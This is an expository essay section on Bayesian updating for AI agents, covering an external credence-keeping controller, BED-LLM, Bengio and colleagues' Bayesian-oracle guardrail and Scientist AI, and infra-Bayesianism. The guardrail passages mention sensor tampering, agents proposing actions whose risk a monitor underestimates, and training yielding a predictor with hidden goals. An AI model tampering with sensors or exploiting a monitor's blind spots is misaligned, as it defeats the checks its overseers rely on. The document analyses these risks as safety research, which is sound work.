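Instead of accepting the credences a language model produces, a designer can keep the probabilities in a separate program, train a network to estimate what an ideal Bayesian would believe, or replace the single prior with sets of distributions and plan for the worst case. Each approach gives up a different part of conditionalization. Designers can use the first one now, but someone has to estimate the likelihoods. The other two have stronger theoretical guarantees, but those guarantees depend on calculations too large for most realistic problems.

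### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast two agents to explain why these problems tend to occur together. Alexei is playing a video game from outside it. He can hold a complete model of the game in his head, and he affects it only by pressing buttons. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand.

Most of the theory of conditionalization, including Hutter's AIXI, describes an agent like Alexei. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store an exact description of it, and the true hypothesis won't be among those she considers. Her own reasoning is also part of that world. To predict that world exactly, she would need the results of calculations she hasn't finished, so she is uncertain about logic as well as facts.

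Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to include something close to the truth, but it takes longer to update. A bigger computer would update the list faster, but the computer is itself part of the world that Emmy has to model.

### Keeping the probabilities outside the language model

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models don't need to be Bayesian, but that the controller, the program directing them, should be. The controller stores credences about whatever matters for the task and treats each message from a model or tool as evidence. In one of their examples, a system failure has three possible causes: a memory leak, a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events), or a change in an outside service.

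Suppose the controller starts with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in these causes. An agent reads the logs and blames a memory leak. In past failures, it blamed a leak 80% of the time when there was one and 20% of the time when there wasn't. Later, a second agent with the same track record also blames a leak.

| Cause | Before | After one report | After two, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
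| Memory leak | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Race condition | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Outside service | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

If the second agent only repeated the first one's summary, the controller's probability should have stayed at 0.80. Treating five reports from the same source as independent would raise it to 0.999. This is a serious risk because agents often run on the same model and read the same documents.

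Papamarkou and colleagues propose raising each agent's likelihood to a power, as Grünwald and van Ommen did for misspecified models. With an exponent of 1/2, the two reports count as one, and the credence in a leak is 0.80. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest setting the exponents by how well each agent predicted past outcomes. But two copies of one agent can have the same records as two independent agents, for whom 0.94 would be correct. The controller would also need to know how often the agents make the same mistakes. Papamarkou and colleagues list this kind of pooling among the open research problems.

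Their best argument for a separate controller is that token probabilities measure a model's certainty about its next word, which may be high even when the cause of the failure is very uncertain. Explicit credences about the cause let the controller work out whether another query is worth the resources it uses, as Good recommended, and when to call a human. They concede that there is limited evidence that systems run by ordinary prompting do worse because they lack such a layer, and they offer their examples as starting points rather than complete algorithms.

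The controller conditionalizes on a fixed list of causes, so it still assumes the list is complete. If an expired certificate had caused the failure, the controller would assign high probability to whichever of the three listed causes best fitted the messages.

### BED-LLM's shortcut

BED-LLM, the system for playing 20 Questions, gets round the fixed list by asking a language model for new hypotheses on every turn. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, describe how it updates:

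1. The model suggests a varied batch of candidates, given the questions and answers so far.
2. The model estimates how likely each past answer would be if a given candidate were correct. The program discards any candidate that makes one of those answers too improbable.
3. The program removes duplicates and gives every remaining candidate the same probability. Candidates that survive the next answer stay on the list.

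It then chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the player knew the right candidate. In an example with celebrities, "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because its answer is nearly as hard to predict but knowing who the person is would hardly help.

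The filtering matters a great deal. These are the success rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 animals:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ask the model for each question | 45% |
| Ask it to reason before each question | 62% |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 25% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question | 70% |
| BED-LLM | 93% |

Without the filter, the model's candidates often included animals that earlier answers had ruled out. Choudhury and colleagues avoid a full Bayesian update because it would need too many calls to the model. They also distrust the model's prior, which puts too much weight on a few candidates.

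BED-LLM therefore eliminates possibilities, as conditionalization does, but does not preserve the ratios between the probabilities of those that remain. Suppose three answers each had probability 0.9 if the animal were an otter and 0.5 if it were a beaver. From equal priors, conditionalization would give the otter 85%. BED-LLM gives both animals the same probability as long as 0.5 is above its threshold. A wrong answer can also permanently exclude the right animal, because the program checks every suggestion against the whole history and may reject that animal each time the model proposes it.

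These shortcuts suit a game with mostly clear answers, but they would work much less well for medical diagnosis, where a doctor often has to combine many weak pieces of evidence. Newer models may not need an outside system like this, since Filbry and colleagues found that models updated much better when they could reason step by step and run code.

### A guardrail that assumes the worst plausible theory

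An agent with good credences may still do harm if it has low credence in a theory that predicts the harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail conditionalizes on a stream of observations in the ordinary way, but it assesses risk using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible instead of averaging over all its theories.

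To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by credence. A theory makes the shortlist if its credence is at least a fraction α of the total credence in itself and every theory ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories about some action:

| Theory | Credence | Fraction of the running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1 | 1% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 2% |
| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 60% |
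| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 90% |

The average risk is 4.5%, so a guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5% would allow this one. With α at 0.03, the shortlist is A, B and C, and the estimated risk is 60%, so the guardrail blocks the action. With α at 0.1, only A and B remain, and the estimate is 2%.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | T) for any T on the shortlist,

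at every time and for every action, provided that α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory.

The proof uses a variant of the martingale property. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior never rises. The probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is therefore at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is greater than α. Since all the posteriors add up to at most 1, the true theory must then be on the shortlist, and the highest risk on the shortlist is at least as high as the true risk.

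The condition on α is strict. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.005. An α that low would put D on the shortlist and raise the estimate to 90%. With the same δ and a prior of one in a million, α must be below one in 20 million. The designer also can't check the condition directly, because she doesn't know which theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on simulated slot machines with ten arms, which explode if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally probable theories about the rewards, so the guarantee is informative only when α is below 1/1,024. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented deaths but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Values in between did about as well as averaging over all the theories, which is disappointing because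 the guardrail takes more work.

### If the true theory is missing

The guarantee fails if the true theory has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations, credence would then concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, as in Berk's theorem. But the theory that best predicts the observations may be badly wrong about harm, especially if harm is rare in the data.

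One of their examples shows how hard it is to learn about harm even when the true theory is on the list. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record it. Their predictions match until someone tampers with the sensors, after which the records favour the wrong theory. A small enough α keeps both theories on the shortlist until the first failure. If tampering counts as harm under the correct theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

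The other obstacle is computation, because a program can update 1,024 theories exactly but not every theory of a hospital or a power grid. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior, and say that finding the shortlist is much harder than estimating the posterior alone. A risk figure based on that estimate would no longer be a guaranteed upper limit, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

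### Scientist AI

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* became part of a larger programme called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the programme's aim of building an intelligent system that makes predictions but has no goals. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build this system.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the most detailed account so far. A neural network stores the beliefs, as estimates of

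P_now(statement) = P_prior(statement | the whole training dataset),

for true-or-false statements in ordinary language. This has the same form as ur-prior conditionalization. The designers don't feed the results of the network's predictions back into the current training run. They can add later observations to a larger dataset and train again.

The dataset distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X". An article is evidence that its author made a claim, and the network has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The same correction helped the radio listener and the mathematician facing a troll, who both had to consider how the news reached them. The distinction should also stop the network from just repeating what people say. Bengio and colleagues specify what this processing must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm.

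The network can estimate a probability directly, or it can average over possible explanations. Suppose it directly estimates a 10% chance that an action will cause harm. It also estimates a 30% chance that a valve is faulty, and puts the chance of harm at 60% if the valve is faulty and 5% if it isn't. Averaging gives 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5%. A guardrail with a limit of 15% would allow the action under the direct estimate but block it under the average. Training penalizes such disagreements. *Latent Coherence* (2026) proposes testing whether the two estimates agree in ordinary language models, which get no such training.

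The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns a different danger from the earlier bound, which is that training might produce a network with hidden goals. It states that

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects. These reasons are sensible, but nobody has measured either number for a real network.

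The theorem also defines danger by the ideal posterior rather than by the truth. If the prior or the data leave out a hazard, an honest predictor will miss it too, and Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't establish whether this happens. The theorem therefore holds without realizability, but protection from real harm still requires something like it.

Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to it, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

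### Infra-Bayesianism

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing infra-Bayesianism, a theory that weakens the realizability assumption. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent values each plan by its expected payoff under the least favourable distribution in the set.

An agent can believe something about part of its world without describing the rest if each of its hypotheses is a set of probability distributions. For example, one hypothesis might contain every distribution in which the digits in even-numbered positions of a sequence are all 0, with no restriction on the other digits. The agent can then learn to bet on the even positions even if the odd ones come from a process too complicated for it to model. An ordinary Bayesian can only consider the claim about even positions as part of complete theories of the sequence, and might reject it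 because those theories predict the odd positions badly.

Philosophers who represent opinions by sets of probabilities usually conditionalize each member, which can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a parcel is in one of three lockers. The probability that it is in the first is exactly 1/3, and the agent knows nothing about how the other 2/3 divides between the second and third. If it is in the third, she wins $1 automatically. Otherwise, someone tells her that it isn't in the third, and she wins $1 if she correctly guesses which of the other two holds it.

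Before hearing anything, she should plan to name the second locker. She then wins if the parcel is in either the second or the third, which has probability 2/3. If she plans to name the first, her chance could be as low as 1/3. But suppose she hears that the parcel isn't in the third locker and conditionalizes every member of her set. The probability of the first locker is now at least 1/3, while that of the second could be 0, so she switches to the first.

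The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping track of what she would have won if the evidence had been different. Let V be the worst-case expected payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let g be her payoff if the evidence E is false. After learning E, the value of a plan f is

[V(f if E, g if not) − V(0 if E, g if not)] / [V(1 if E, g if not) − V(0 if E, g if not)].

Here g is 1, because she wins if the parcel is in the third locker. Naming the first locker is worth (1/3 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1/3, and naming the second is worth 2/3, so she keeps to her plan. If the set has only one member, the formula gives the ordinary conditional expectation.

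So the agent has to store a set of probabilities and, for each member of the set, the payoff from possibilities that didn't happen. This is a large departure from conditionalization, because two agents with the same prior opinions and the same evidence can value the same bet differently if they had different amounts at stake in those other possibilities. If g had been 0 in the example, naming the first locker would have been worth 1 and naming the second would have been worth 0.

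The agent still needs a weak form of realizability. The true environment has to belong to at least one of her sets, but she doesn't have to describe it exactly. With this weaker assumption, successful learning guarantees only that she does about as well in the long run as the best worst-case payoff for that set, which may be far below what she could have achieved with a more precise hypothesis.

Wide sets make her very cautious. If her probabilities for some event range from 0.1 to 0.9, she will pay at most $0.10 for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens, and will want at least $0.90 to sell one. If a set includes an environment in which every action ends in disaster, all actions have the same worst case, so she has no reason to choose one over another. The designer therefore has to leave some possibilities out, and choosing which ones is much like choosing a prior.

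Planning also takes more computation. For each plan, the agent has to find the least favourable distribution, which can differ between plans, so it is in effect playing a game against its environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves limits on how much such an agent loses while it learns, but does not address how to compute the agent's choices efficiently.
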